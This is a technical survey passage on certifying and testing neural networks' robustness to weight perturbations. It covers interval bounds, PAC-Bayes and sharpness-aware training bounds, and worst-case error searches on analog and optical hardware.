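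On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, training with the new loss made a convolutional network more robust but lowered its accuracy with unperturbed weights by 16 points. When every weight could move by 0.001, the accuracy of an ordinary network fell from 58.7% to 13.1%, while that of the network trained with the new loss fell from 42.7% to 38.7%. At ε = 0.0025, the accuracy of the network trained with the new loss fell to 11.5%.

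The loss helped much more against rounding. When Tsai and colleagues stored the MNIST weights in 2 bits, accuracy fell by 85 points for the network with ordinary training and by 29 points for the network trained with their loss.

### Interval propagation and linear relaxation

Interval propagation tightens the certificate by keeping a separate range for each neuron. Starting from the fixed input, it computes the lowest and highest weighted sums each neuron can reach when its weights and inputs vary within their ranges. If the activation function never decreases, applying it to these two sums gives the ends of the neuron's output range. The output ranges then become the input ranges for the next layer.

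In the two-layer example, the hidden ranges are 2.8 to 3.2 and 0.8 to 1.2. Computing the two class scores separately gives a guaranteed margin of 0.76, while computing their difference directly gives the exact value, 0.80. Inactive neurons no longer cause problems, because their range is zero. In the three-layer counterexample, interval propagation gives the correct value of 0.40.

With one hidden layer and no shared weights, the result for each pair of classes is exact, because every neuron has its own weights and can reach its worst value independently of the others. With a second hidden layer, the result may not be exact. Suppose one neuron's output lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and two later neurons copy it. Their difference is always zero, but interval propagation treats the copies as independent and puts the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors add up and grow from layer to layer,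 much as in the theorem of Tsai and colleagues.

Linear relaxation keeps track of such dependencies. It bounds each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of earlier quantities instead of by two numbers. If a ReLU's input s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output is at least zero and at most u(s − l)/(u − l). In the example of the two copies, the method subtracts one formula from the other and gets exactly zero. Unlike perturbed inputs alone, perturbed weights create products of two uncertain quantities, a weight and its input, which the method must also bound by linear functions.

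Weng and colleagues published a certificate for weight perturbations in 2020. According to Tsai and colleagues, developers can combine it with interval propagation to train robust networks, but it needs an additional optimisation routine, and its complicated form makes generalisation hard to analyse. Tsai and colleagues use a looser, simpler formula, which made the Rademacher theorem possible.

An exact method that works for every large network is unlikely. For input perturbations, AIST lists exact verifiers that handled 300 ReLU neurons in 2017 and more than 100,000 in 2019. These tools exploit the fact that a ReLU network with fixed weights is piecewise linear in its input. When weights in several layers are perturbed, the output contains products of unknowns. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) uses such networks to encode a problem about systems of equations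 over the real numbers, which shows that verification with each weight confined to an interval is at least as hard as that problem. This result concerns the hardest networks, so particular networks may still have good approximate certificates. The paper also states that every robustness notion in the verification literature perturbs the input, but this overlooks the work on weight perturbation by Weng and colleagues and by Tsai and colleagues.

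### What recent certificates reach

The most developed recent use of weight certificates is in updating trained models. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest box of weights within which a model keeps a required accuracy on its original task. A developer can then retrain the model on new data by any method and still guarantee that accuracy by moving each weight back to the nearest point in the box.

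Interval propagation can certify a network's accuracy over a box of weights in at most four times the time of an ordinary pass through the network. The calculation is differentiable, so the box can be widened by following a gradient while a penalty keeps the accuracy above the requirement. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so the optimisation uses a smooth substitute, and the final certificate is computed with the true accuracy. An earlier method, InterContiNet, started with a large box and shrank it until it met the requirement, but its intervals tended to collapse.

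To extend the guarantee to unseen inputs, they apply Hoeffding's inequality to held-out examples. Their certified error counts an example as wrong if interval propagation cannot rule out an error anywhere in the box, so it is an upper bound on both W and S. Only S, the error of the single worst network, matters to a developer who installs one update. The inequality requires a box chosen without looking at the examples, so if the developer used some of them to widen the box, the final certificate needs fresh ones.

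Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a network with two small convolutional layers on MNIST, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and classifiers that work on the outputs of language models. In the last group, a test on multilingual reviews gave non-trivial guarantees on every benchmark. They warn that the bounds from interval propagation become looser as networks get deeper and wider. Changes in the early layers widen the output range most, so the optimisation allows little weight change there and most of it in the last layers. In a deep network, the early layers can end up practically frozen. Such a certified box suits a developer who retrains the last layers, but it is of little use against memory faults, which can occur in any layer.

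Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, apply weight certificates to the training data instead. They build on stability, the idea that if replacing one training example hardly changes what a network learns, the network cannot depend much on the peculiarities of its sample. They track intervals through training to obtain a box containing every set of weights that training could have reached after any such replacement. A certificate over this box then bounds how much the loss can change.

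One training set is not enough to bound the gap between training loss and loss on new data, because another sample might be less stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also certify what happens when k examples change at once, and discount each result by e^(−βk). The largest discounted value, B, gives

expected gap ≤ B · exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8) with confidence 1 − δ.

With β = 1/√n and 95% confidence, the exponential factor is 3.9 for any training set size. If the loss change grows in proportion to the number of replaced examples, k, the discounted value is largest near k = √n. For 10,000 training examples, the intervals must therefore stay narrow with about 100 replacements, which is much harder than with one.

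They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound computational methods, on problems ranging from toy data sets to classification heads, the small final layers added to a language model for a particular task. The main theorem bounds the average gap over all training sets that could have been drawn, not the gap for a particular trained network, so a buyer still needs held-out examples to learn how one finished classifier behaves under weight changes.

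## PAC-Bayes bounds and sharpness-aware training

PAC-Bayes bounds use the training data instead of held-out examples. They apply to networks with random noise on their weights, so they directly bound the error averaged over that noise. They don't bound the error under the worst perturbation, even though they are the theory behind sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for the most harmful weight perturbation.

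### A bound for a randomly perturbed network

A PAC-Bayes theorem compares two probability distributions over the weights. The developer fixes the prior P before looking at the training data, for example as a Gaussian centred on zero. The posterior Q may depend on the data, and here it is the distribution of w + u, the trained weights plus random noise. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, give the theorem in this form for n training examples, with confidence 1 − δ:

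A ≤ Â + 2√(2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)).

A is the average perturbed error on new inputs, and Â is the same average on the training examples. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q's density / P's density) over weights drawn from Q. It is zero if Q and P are equal, and grows as Q becomes narrower or moves away from P.

A sharper version of the theorem follows in three steps:

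1. For any fixed network, the training error is usually close to the true error. More exactly, the average of exp(n · kl(training error‖true error)) over all possible training sets is at most 2√n.
2. The prior doesn't depend on the data, so the same limit holds when the network is a random draw from P. By Markov's inequality, the average of this exponential over P is at most 2√n/δ for the actual training set, with confidence 1 − δ.
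3. For any quantity φ, the average of φ over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(φ) over P. Setting φ to n · kl(training error‖true error) carries the limit from P to Q.

Because kl is convex, the result also holds for the averaged errors:

kl(Â‖A) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

Step 3 holds for every Q at once, so the developer may choose Q after training. Allowing this choice adds the divergence term to the bound. AIST's bound on the average perturbed error has the same form, with a divergence of zero.

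The divergence depends on how much noise the network tolerates. AIST's MNIST networks have 121,930 weights. If these all have about the same absolute value, the prior's standard deviation matches that value, and Q is uniform on the relative box with α = 0.01, then each weight adds about 5.3 to the divergence, for a total of about 650,000. With 60,000 training examples, the limit on A is then 99.998% even if no perturbed network makes a training error. At α = 1, each weight adds only 0.9 and the limit falls to 84%. By comparison, 5,000 held-out examples with an observed error rate of 1% gave a limit of 1.3%.

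A better prior can tighten the bound. If the prior is centred on the random initial weights, the trained weights affect the bound only through their distance from those initial weights. Neyshabur and colleagues say that their own formula gives much looser bounds than those of Dziugaite and Roy, who obtained non-vacuous bounds by evaluating a PAC-Bayes bound numerically.

### From the random network back to the trained one

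A developer who installs the unperturbed network wants a bound on its error, not on an average over noisy copies. Neyshabur and colleagues make the conversion with noise that rarely moves the outputs by more than a fraction of the margin. For a chosen margin γ, their argument runs as follows:

1. Choose the noise so that, with probability at least 1/2, no class score moves by γ/4 or more on any possible input.
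2. Keep only the draws that meet this condition. Discarding up to half of the draws changes the divergence from KL to at most 2(KL + 1).
3. Two scores that each move by less than γ/4 change their difference by less than γ/2. So wherever the trained network is wrong, every kept network has a margin below γ/2.
4. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the kept networks, but count an example as an error if its margin is at most γ/2.
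5. On the training set, a kept network can have such a small margin only where the trained network's own margin is below γ.

Let T(γ) be the share of training examples on which the trained network's margin is at most γ. The result is

error of the unperturbed network ≤ T(γ) + 4√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1)).

The noise no longer appears in either error rate, only in the divergence. It was used only to prove the bound, and draws outside the kept set can increase the error by any amount without affecting it. The bound therefore does not limit the error when the weights are changed.

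To choose the noise, Neyshabur and colleagues need to know how far it moves the scores. They prove that if each layer's perturbation has a spectral norm of at most 1/L of the layer's own, where L is the number of layers, the class scores move by at most

e · B · (product of the layers' spectral norms) · (sum over layers of perturbation norm / layer norm).

Here B is the largest possible norm of an input. This bound holds for every perturbation of the stated size, including the worst one. The probabilistic step comes afterwards and estimates the spectral norm of Gaussian noise.

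This estimate depends on the same cancellation that makes random testing miss the worst case. In a network with four layers of 1,000 neurons, noise with standard deviation σ on every weight has a spectral norm of at most 139σ in every layer, with probability at least 1/2. The noise in one layer has a Euclidean length of about 1,000σ, and a perturbation of the same length concentrated in a single direction would have a spectral norm of about 1,000σ. If the proof had to cover such perturbations, the noise would have to be about seven times smaller, which would make the divergence about 50 times larger.

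The final bound is still vacuous for ordinary networks. If the prior and the noise have the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). The constants in the proof make σ very small, which makes the divergence large. A network with four layers of 128 neurons would need about 440 million training examples to bring the penalty below 100%, assuming the largest margin that the weights allow and weight matrices of rank one, the simplest possible.

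### The theorem behind sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness is the rise in the loss when the weights move a little. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, measure it at the worst point of a Euclidean ball of radius ρ. Let Ŝ(ρ) be the highest training error of any single network in the ball. For a network with d weights, their theorem states that, with confidence 1 − δ,

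error of the unperturbed network ≤ Ŝ(ρ) + √((d · ln(1 + c‖w‖²/ρ²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + 8 ln(6n + 3d)) / (n − 1)),

where c = (1 + √(ln n / d))² is close to 1 for a large network.

The proof starts from a PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the weights, so both error rates are averages over the noise. It then replaces each average.

On the training side, Foret and colleagues use the fact that Gaussian noise in many dimensions almost always has nearly the same length. With probability at least 1 − 1/√n, it is no longer than

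ρ = σ√d · (1 + √(ln n / d)).

With 121,930 weights and n = 60,000 examples, ρ is about 352σ. The average training error over the noise is at most the maximum over the ball of radius ρ plus 1/√n, which accounts for the few draws that fall outside the ball. Replacing the average with the maximum keeps the upper bound valid but makes it looser.

Foret and colleagues assume that adding random noise to the weights does not lower the test error on average. The unperturbed network's test error is then at most the average perturbed test error, so any upper bound on that average also bounds the unperturbed network's error. They expect the assumption to hold for the final trained weights, but not for all possible weights.

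The training side can become much looser in this replacement. Near a minimum of the training loss the gradient is close to zero, and the rise in the loss depends on the curvature. The curvature in each direction is an eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Random noise of length ρ raises the loss on average by

½ρ² · (mean eigenvalue),

and the worst perturbation of that length raises it by

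½ρ² · (largest eigenvalue).

If a network has a million weights and its loss has curvature 24 in 1,000 directions and is flat in the rest, its worst-case sharpness is 1,000 times its average sharpness. A bound on generalisation requires only the average, but the maximum is used because it suggests a training method, sharpness-aware training.

### What the theorem can certify

The perturbations appear only in the training term Ŝ(ρ), so the theorem bounds neither S (the error of the worst single network on new inputs) nor W (the worst-case perturbed error).

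Applying the theorem to every perturbed network would give S only if the assumption that noise does not lower the error also held at the worst perturbed network. PAC-Bayes allows the theorem to be applied this way because it holds for all weights at once. For perturbations of length up to ρ′, the training maximum would run over a ball of radius ρ + ρ′, and the penalty would grow slightly. The noise assumption fails, however, if the harmful perturbations form a region narrower than the noise, because the noise then moves most copies of the network out of that region and lowers the error. Training does not rule out such a region, and a deliberate attacker would look for one.

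Even for the unperturbed network, the bound is vacuous unless the training set is large compared with the number of weights. There are two cases:

- If ρ is at most ‖w‖, the logarithm in the penalty is at least about ln 2. The penalty then exceeds 100% whenever n is below about 0.69d.
- If ρ is larger than ‖w‖, the ball contains the point where all weights are zero and everything close to it. Since one can shrink a ReLU network without changing its predicted classes, the ball contains a small copy of every possible network, including one that reverses the trained network's scores and gets every example wrong that the trained network gets right. For a network that fits its training data, Ŝ(ρ) is then close to 100%.

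ResNet-34, with about 22 million weights, would need more than 15 million training images before the theorem could give an error bound below 100%. The last line of the proof before the final simplification has a penalty about half as large, which lowers the requirement to 3.8 million images. ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.3 million.

Foret and colleagues replace the theorem's penalty with an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights and tune the perturbation radius ρ on validation data. They do not use the theorem to calculate error rates. Their default is ρ = 0.05, while the theorem requires a radius about as large as the norm of the whole weight vector.

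### How the training searches for the maximum

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights w that make the highest loss in the surrounding ball as low as possible. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and compute the gradient of their loss at w.
2. Rescale this gradient to length ρ and call it u. If the loss were linear, u would be the worst perturbation in the ball.
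3. Compute the gradient of the loss again, this time at w + u.
4. Go back to w and move it against the second gradient.

Sharpness-aware training takes two gradient computations per step instead of one. To compensate, Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for up to twice as many passes through the data and reported its best result. Their method still lowered the test error in nearly every comparison. On CIFAR-10, the error of a wide residual network fell from 2.2% to 1.6%, and on ImageNet that of ResNet-152 fell from 20.3% to 18.4%. The method also helps when many training labels are wrong. With 80% label noise, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 77.9%, compared with 26.2% for ordinary training.

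Sharpness-aware training also produces flatter networks. For one network, the largest curvature of the training loss was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after sharpness-aware training. A weight perturbation of size ρ = 0.05 can raise the loss by 0.03 when the curvature is 24, but by only 0.00125 when it is 1.

The search finds only a lower limit on the true maximum, and for a single step this limit can be very low. Foret and colleagues repeated the training with up to five gradient steps per search and recorded the sharpness at the end, measured as the rise in training error:

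| Gradient steps per search | Sharpness found, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Sharpness found, CIFAR-100 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.77% | 0.82 | 16.72% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 2.76% | 1.83 | 16.59% |
| 3 | 1.49 | 2.73% | 2.36 | 16.62% |
| 5 | 2.26 | 2.77% | 2.82 | 16.60% |

On CIFAR-10, the sharpness measured with five steps was 13 times that measured with one. Each row describes a different network, because the number of steps also changed the training, but the ordering is what an incomplete search should produce. Foret and colleagues report that one step was enough for most of the training and fell short only near the end. The estimate was still rising at five steps, so the true maximum may be higher still.

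The test error hardly changed. Training evidently needs only a perturbation harmful enough to push the weights towards flatter regions, not the worst one. A robustness test has to find the worst perturbation, so a single gradient step that works well in training can be a poor way to test the finished network.

When Foret and colleagues replaced the searched perturbation with Gaussian noise rescaled to the same length during training, the resulting network was less accurate on test images. However, matching the lengths puts noise at a disadvantage, because in a network with a million weights, a random perturbation typically moves only a thousandth of its length along the gradient. A comparison with larger noise would better show whether training benefits from the search itself or just from a stronger perturbation.

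A network trained this way may resist small weight changes better, but the perturbation ratio that ρ covers depends on ‖w‖. The ball contains the whole relative box only if α‖w‖ is at most ρ. With 121,930 weights of typical size 0.05, ‖w‖ is about 17.5, so the default ball covers ratios only up to 0.3%.

### One perturbation for all examples or one for each

Foret and colleagues found that the number of examples sharing a perturbation matters. When they trained on several processors, each processor searched for its own perturbation using only its own examples. They call the resulting measure m-sharpness, where m is the number of examples that share a perturbation.

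The measure ranges from the training version of S, where all n training examples share one perturbation, to the training version of W, where each example has its own. Splitting a group never lowers the measure, for the same reason that W is never below S.

The difference between shared and per-example perturbations can be large at a minimum of the training loss. Suppose two examples have gradients of equal length in opposite directions. The gradients sum to zero, so a small shared perturbation barely changes the total loss. If each example instead has its own worst-case perturbation of size ρ, both losses rise in proportion to ρ. The total training loss can therefore look flat while individual predictions remain sensitive to changes in the weights.

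In a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, smaller groups tended to give a lower test error and made sharpness a better predictor of the gap between training and test error. The theorem does not explain this, since smaller groups raise the training term and make the bound looser. The method therefore does not work by minimising this bound.

### Does sharpness predict generalisation?

The evidence that sharpness predicts generalisation comes mostly from image classifiers. According to Foret and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues compared 40 measures of network complexity in 2019 and found that a measure based on sharpness correlated most highly with generalisation. Foret and colleagues tested m-sharpness, which is computed on groups of m training examples, on two public tasks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. The measure became more informative as m fell, so the sharpness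 of the whole training set, which appears in their theorem, predicted generalisation less well than the sharpness of small groups.

Neyshabur and colleagues object that sharpness in a ball of fixed size depends on how the weights are scaled, so it can't predict generalisation by itself. For example, a network with one ReLU neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 outputs 1 for an input of 1, and lowering the outgoing weight by 0.1 reduces the output to 0.9. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function and test error unchanged, but lowering the outgoing weight by 0.1 now reduces the output to 0.

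A useful measure must therefore account for the size of the weights. PAC-Bayes does this through the divergence, which compares the noise with the length of the weight vector. AIST's relative box also does this. In the example, reducing the outgoing weight by 10% lowers the output to 0.9 both before and after the rescaling.

Sharpness-aware training lowers test error, but this doesn't prove that flatness correlates with generalisation. The method changes the whole course of training, so the improvement could come from something other than flatness. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and a competition from 2020 can't settle the separate question of whether worst-case sharpness predicts generalisation in large modern networks.

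### Adversarial weight perturbation

Sharpness-aware minimisation has a counterpart for networks that must resist manipulated inputs. Adversarial training finds small changes to the training images that fool the network and trains it to classify the changed images correctly. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu and colleagues, 2020) adds a search over the weights. According to *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the method generates the adversarial inputs, looks for a weight perturbation that raises the loss on them, and updates the weights to lower the perturbed network's loss.

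A bound like Foret and colleagues' also holds if an example counts as wrong whenever some allowed change to the input makes the network misclassify it. The bound then limits the error on manipulated new inputs. The bound's training error may again be taken at the worst weight perturbation in a ball, but the error on new inputs is that of the network with its trained weights, so the bound would cover a worst case over inputs but not over weights.

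Robustness to weight changes can conflict with robustness to input changes. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that small weight perturbations during training somewhat improved the best robustness to manipulated inputs, while larger ones reduced it considerably. The paper attributes this reduction to the network having to use capacity to resist weight changes. It attributes most of the method's benefit to a reduction in robust overfitting, in which robustness on new inputs falls while robustness on the training inputs keeps rising.

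Robustness to input attacks is not reliable evidence of robustness to weight perturbations, or the reverse. A network that performed best in a comparison under input attacks may have been trained with only very small weight perturbations. Testing robustness to weight perturbations therefore requires perturbing the weights.

### Noise that fits the network's sensitivity

Most PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks put the same amount of noise on every weight. Two papers from 2026 change this. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, describe the network's response to weight changes with a sensitivity matrix, A_s. It must satisfy

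largest change of any class score ≤ ‖A_s u‖

for every input. They then choose the noise that minimises an upper limit on the divergence. If A_s stretches a direction by a factor s, the variance of the noise in that direction is

σ² / (1 + 65 s²‖w‖²/γ²).

Sensitive directions therefore receive little noise, and directions that hardly affect the scores receive more.

The gain depends on the structure one may assume for A_s. All the bounds contain the same kind of product of weight norms, multiplied by a factor that depends on the layer width h and the number of classes K. The comparison below is for four layers of 1,000 neurons and ten classes, and ignores constants that the formulas leave open:

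| Bound | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | h ln(Lh) | 8,300 |
| Yi and colleagues, A_s diagonal | h² | 1,000,000 |
| Yi and colleagues, A_s of low rank | K | 10 |

The penalty grows with the square root of the factor. The low-rank version would reduce it about 29-fold, but the diagonal version makes it 11 times larger. Yi and colleagues state that a structured bound is valid only for networks whose response to perturbations fits the structure. Other networks require the diagonal form. For an ordinary dense network, the older bound is therefore better, because it uses the small spectral norm of random noise and the diagonal form does not.

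Jin and colleagues allow the noise on different weights to be correlated. Their bound concerns manipulated inputs, and its penalty falls as the determinant of the correlation matrix rises and as the spectral norms of related matrices fall. The penalty is smallest when the noise is uncorrelated, which favours making the weights' uncertainties as independent as possible. Jin and colleagues turn this into a training penalty estimated from the covariance of the neurons' outputs, and they report that adding it to existing training methods improves robustness to input attacks.

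Yi and colleagues bound the ordinary error of the unperturbed network, and Jin and colleagues bound its error on manipulated inputs. Neither paper bounds the worst-case perturbed error. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) gives a related bound for a classifier that takes a majority vote over many random weight perturbations, but its worst case is again over changes to the input rather than the weights.

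### Using the same lemma for the worst case

The adversarial Rademacher bound of Tsai and colleagues shows that W can be bounded using training data. The PAC-Bayes argument can also give such a bound, with a short addition missing from the papers above.

Consider the set of all perturbations that move no class score by γ/4 or more on any input. If one of them causes an error on some example, the unperturbed network's margin there must be below γ/2. The worst-case perturbed error over this set is therefore at most the share of new inputs with a margin of at most γ/2. Repeating the conversion of Neyshabur and colleagues with this margin gives

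W ≤ T(3γ/2) + 4√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1)).

The penalty is the same as before, so the bound is just as vacuous for ordinary networks. With held-out examples the penalty disappears, and the certificate is a margin above γ/2, where γ is fixed in advance.

We can use the perturbation lemma's bound on the change in scores to decide which perturbations belong to the set, without any randomness. Suppose that in a four-layer network, each layer's perturbation has a spectral norm of at most a fraction τ of the spectral norm of the layer's weights. The lemma certifies an example for τ up to 6.5% if the example has the largest margin that the weights allow. If the margin is 1% of that maximum, the largest certified τ falls to 0.065%. Certificates that track each neuron's range separately can replace the lemma here, and they avoid its product of spectral norms.

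## Analog and optical hardware: random devices against searched devices

Digital memory returns the stored bits exactly unless a fault flips one, but in an analog chip practically every weight is slightly wrong from the moment it is programmed. A manufacturer can test or simulate random chips to measure the combined effect of these errors. Searching for the most harmful combination gives far worse results than random testing, and people who work on such hardware disagree about how much that matters.

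### Weights stored as conductances

Compute-in-memory chips do their arithmetic where they store the weights, which saves the time and energy of moving data between memory and processor. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the basic circuit, called a crossbar. It is a grid of wires with a programmable resistor at each crossing. The inputs arrive on the rows as voltages V₁, …, Vₙ. A resistor with conductance gᵢ passes a current Vᵢgᵢ into its column, and the currents in the column add up to

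I = V₁g₁ + … + Vₙgₙ.

This is a neuron's weighted sum, and all columns produce their sums at the same time. Digital circuits then apply the activation function.

The conductances never exactly match their targets. Fabrication defects make devices differ from one another, and the material responds a little randomly, so programming the same device twice gives two different values. Write-verify limits the resulting error. After each programming pulse, the chip's controller reads the conductance. If it differs from the target by more than a set tolerance t, the controller sends another pulse and checks again. This usually takes a few rounds.

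One device can hold only 1 to 4 bits, so a weight needs several devices. With 2 bits per device, an 8-bit weight needs four, and their errors are multiplied by 1, 4, 16 and 64 before being added. If no device is off by more than t, the weight is off by at most 85t. The weight runs from 0 to 255, so the largest error is a fraction t/3 of the range.

In *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) assume that each weight can be off by up to 0.03. This corresponds to t = 0.09 if the weights are scaled to a range of 1. The paper gives t as 0.1 in one place and 0.06 in another, and 0.06 would allow an error of only 0.02.

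Write-verify thus defines a perturbation set, a box with the same absolute width for every weight, as in the certificates of Tsai and colleagues.

### Searching for the worst chip

Yan and colleagues look for the single pattern of errors that leaves the fewest images correctly classified:

minimise the number of examples with f(x; w + u) = y, subject to |uᵢ| ≤ 0.03 for every weight.

The same u applies to all the images, so this is the accuracy of the worst single network, the counterpart of S on a fixed data set.

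The number of correct answers has no useful gradient, so the search uses the margins instead. A correctly classified image contributes its margin, and a misclassified one contributes nothing. (Yan and colleagues print this formula with the sign reversed, which would reward the search for correcting errors. Their results suggest that the program had it right.) Gradient descent then minimises

c · (sum of the positive margins) + (largest |uᵢ| − 0.03).

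A larger c gives more priority to causing errors and less to keeping the changes small. Yan and colleagues use binary search to find the largest c for which no weight moves by more than 0.03.

They tested six combinations of network and data set and compared the search with 100,000 random chips and with an older gradient attack. All figures are accuracies:

| Network, data set | No errors in the weights | Worst of 100,000 random chips | Older gradient attack | Search |
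|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12% | 97.34% | 13.44% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 10.00% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 10.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.50% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The random test for VGG-16 took 218 days of computing time, and the search took less than three.

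The older attack stops lowering accuracy at exactly 10%, 0.5% and 0.1% on data sets with 10, 200 and 1,000 classes, which is the accuracy of a network that puts every image in the same class. The newer search gets below this, probably because misclassified images no longer count, which leaves only the images that the network still gets right.

The worst LeNet classifies nearly every image as the digit 1. Its average confidence is 0.90 when it is wrong and 0.47 when it is right, so a system that rejects low-confidence answers would keep most of the errors. But a chip that almost always gives the same answer is easy to spot in a short test after programming.

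### Defences that help the average more than the worst case

According to Yan and colleagues, write-verify with weight errors below 3% keeps the average loss of accuracy under 0.5%. All the searched results in the table assume this limit of 0.03, so write-verify at its usual setting does not protect against the worst case. Tightening the limit helps, but keeping the searched accuracy within 5 points of the original required a limit of 0.009 for LeNet, 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for ConvNet, which would make programming much slower. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the searched accuracy stayed below 20% even at 0.001.

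They also tried two training methods. Variation-aware training adds random errors to the weights during training. Adversarial training uses the search to add harmful ones. With the usual limit of 0.03, the searched accuracies, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Network, data set | Ordinary training | Variation-aware | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.4% | 18.6% | 98.3% |
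| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 32.8% | 34.8% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.0% | 3.6% | 7.4% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that no existing method is very effective. This seems too harsh for ConvNet, where random errors in training raised the worst accuracy found by almost 60 points, but it is fair for the deeper networks. The results in the adversarial column may be inflated, because Yan and colleagues used the same search for training and testing. A follow-up paper, *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023), reports that combining adversarial training with a special kind of random noise improved worst-case accuracy by up to 33%.

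Another defence, SWIM, saves programming time by verifying only the most important weights. It estimates how much an error in each weight would raise the loss, verifies the most sensitive weights first, and stops once the accuracy is good enough. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises both SWIM and the worst-case study.

The linear model shows why this could help the average much more than the worst case. Suppose 100 weights can each change the margin by up to 1, and 10,000 others by up to 0.05. Verifying the 100 sensitive weights cuts their maximum effect to 0.1 each. The standard deviation of the margin, which depends on the sum of the squares, falls by 54%. The worst-case loss, which depends on the plain sum, falls by only 15%, from 600 to 510. The many weights that hardly matter in a random draw still add up when they all move in the harmful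 direction. The weights that SWIM skips also have no guaranteed error limit, so a worst-case analysis would first require finding one.

### An optical processor with 32 tolerances

The simulation by Roy and colleagues uses regression networks, not classifiers. The networks predict physical fields, such as the pressure in a fluid, and the error is the relative difference between the predicted and true fields. The simulation therefore doesn't measure misclassification rates, but it compares random testing with search more thoroughly than the chip studies do.

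The simulated processor passes light through lenses and programmable masks in four layers. Each layer has eight settings that manufacturing fixes only to within a tolerance. Five describe the alignment of the optics, and one describes the phase of a reference beam. The other two describe how much neighbouring pixels in the light modulator blur into each other (crosstalk) and how dark a pixel can get (the extinction ratio). The tolerances on all 32 settings define a 32-dimensional box. Roy and colleagues chose representative tolerances rather than measuring them on a real device.

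The experiment covered 120 trained models, using four tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. For each model, it compared the largest error among 1,000 random devices with the error of the worst device that several search methods could find. The searched device had the larger error in all 120 models, by a factor of 1.06 to 2.71, with a median of 1.63. This was despite the comparison giving random testing an advantage, since the searched device was chosen on one set of examples and tested on another, while the random maximum was taken directly from the second set.

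A search also evaluates many more than 1,000 devices, so Roy and colleagues gave random testing the same budget of 16,256 evaluations on 24 of the models. The searched error was still 1.21 to 2.26 times that of the worst uniformly drawn device. Drawing only corners of the box found larger errors, which came within 10% of the searched error in 8 of the 24 models. For one model per task, they also tried 100,000 uniform draws, and the worst of these had 47% to 68% of the searched error.

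The result does not always hold. Besides the 32 settings, every simulated device has small random errors in its individual pixels, which the main comparison keeps fixed. Roy and colleagues redrew these errors 20 times. In 116 models, the searched settings, averaged over the 20 draws, still did worse than the worst of 200 random devices. In the other four, the average was between 0.67 and just under 1 times the random maximum. The search had used only one set of pixel errors, and in these four models those errors mattered about as much as the settings. Searching over eight sets at once did not change the outcome. Comparing an average with a maximum puts the search at a disadvantage, but a single searched device cannot replace random testing when other errors remain random.

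All four exceptions come from one training method, which had the lowest searched error of the six methods for every task and seed. It takes a model trained on random devices and trains it for 30 more epochs, using a device found by two gradient steps in half the batches and a random device in the other half. On average, its searched error was 13% to 44% lower, depending on the task, than when the extra training used only random devices. Its error was also the lowest under search methods that were not used in training, a check that Yan and colleagues' adversarial training lacks. The gradient steps roughly double the computation needed for the extra training, which may explain part of the improvement. But sharpness-aware minimisation, another of the six methods, needs about as much computation, and its searched error was still higher.

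Training with only random pixel errors helped little on the searched devices, where the models' errors were 3.7 to 39.9 times those on the nominal device.

### Why 32 parameters leave a smaller gap

In the linear model with D equally influential parameters, the worst loss is √(3D) standard deviations and the best of N random draws comes to about √(2 ln N). Roy and colleagues divide one by the other to get

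√(3D / (2 ln N)).

With 1,000 draws, this ratio is 2.6 for 32 parameters and 163 for the 121,930 weights of AIST's network.

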